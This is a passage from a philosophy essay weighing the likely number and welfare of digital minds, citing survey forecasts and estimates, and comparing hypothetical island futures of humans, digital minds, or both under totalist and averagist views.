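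The argument about AI is less of a threat, because partiality is compatible with equal rights.

### How many minds, and how happy?

These comparisons depend on whether there will be many digital minds and whether their lives will be good. Experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 gave a median probability of 20% that the first digital mind would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming the first one arrived by 2040, their median estimates were that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would match that of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two and a trillion after ten. A few respondents expected much slower growth, which raised the average estimate for a trillion to almost 500 years, even leaving out those who answered "never".

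In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The abstract gives a lower figure, hundreds of millions by 2050, and both versions allow for errors of several orders of magnitude. Unlike Caviola and Saad, Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it has enough observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not it feels anything.

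Such a count could greatly overstate how much welfare there is. Shiller expects virtual friends to be a common kind of digital mind, and supposes that each would be active for about six hours a week. A billion of them would be active for as many hours in total as about 54 million people who are awake sixteen hours a day. On his median estimate, most digital minds would be companions, secretaries and game characters made for consumers. If so, humans and digital minds would share the world of 2050, and many of the digital minds would exist because humans wanted them.

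Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned slightly toward expecting digital welfare to be positive overall, with an average of 4.4 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strongly positive. Optimists thought designers would make digital minds happy or that the minds could adjust themselves. Pessimists worried about painful training, dull work and owners who didn't believe their machines could suffer.

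The next table gives the total welfare, then the average, in three of the island futures as the welfare of each digital mind changes. Minds with no welfare don't count toward the average.

| Each digital mind's welfare | Humans only | Voluntary end | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100,000; 50 | 845,000; 76.8 | 474,000; 72.9 |
| 20 | 100,000; 50 | 245,000; 22.3 | 174,000; 26.8 |
| 0 | 100,000; 50 | 45,000; 45 | 74,000; 49.3 |
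| −20 | 100,000; 50 | −155,000; −14.1 | −26,000; −4 |

If digital minds have little welfare, totalists and averagists can disagree about which future is better. A totalist prefers the voluntary end to the humans-only future if each digital mind has more than 5.5 units of welfare, about a tenth of a human's, while an averagist prefers it only if each has more than 50.5. If digital minds have no welfare, both prefer the humans-only future, and the islanders no longer need a prerogative to justify choosing it.

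A totalist who is unsure may still favour the digital minds. Suppose they will have either 80 units each or none. The voluntary end then has a higher expected total than an all-human island only when the chance of 80 is above about 7%. This uncertainty gives little support to the mixed island, which has the highest expected total of the three only when the chance is between 6.5% and 7.25%. The case for sharing has to rest on something else, such as doubt about which moral theory is right or the value of learning more before the islanders die out, which can't be reversed.

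The other verdicts change less. Killing the islanders is even worse if nobody gains from it. Someone who cares about the goods of human life would still want humans to continue but would have to reject uploads, because copies that felt nothing could play in an orchestra without anyone enjoying it.

Mogensen suggests that a mind capable of rational self-direction could matter morally even if it had no welfare, meaning that nothing could be good or bad for it. We would then have a reason not to interfere with its plans, but no reason to help it carry them out. The humans on the mixed island wouldn't owe such minds a share of the harvest, though they might have to leave the minds alone.
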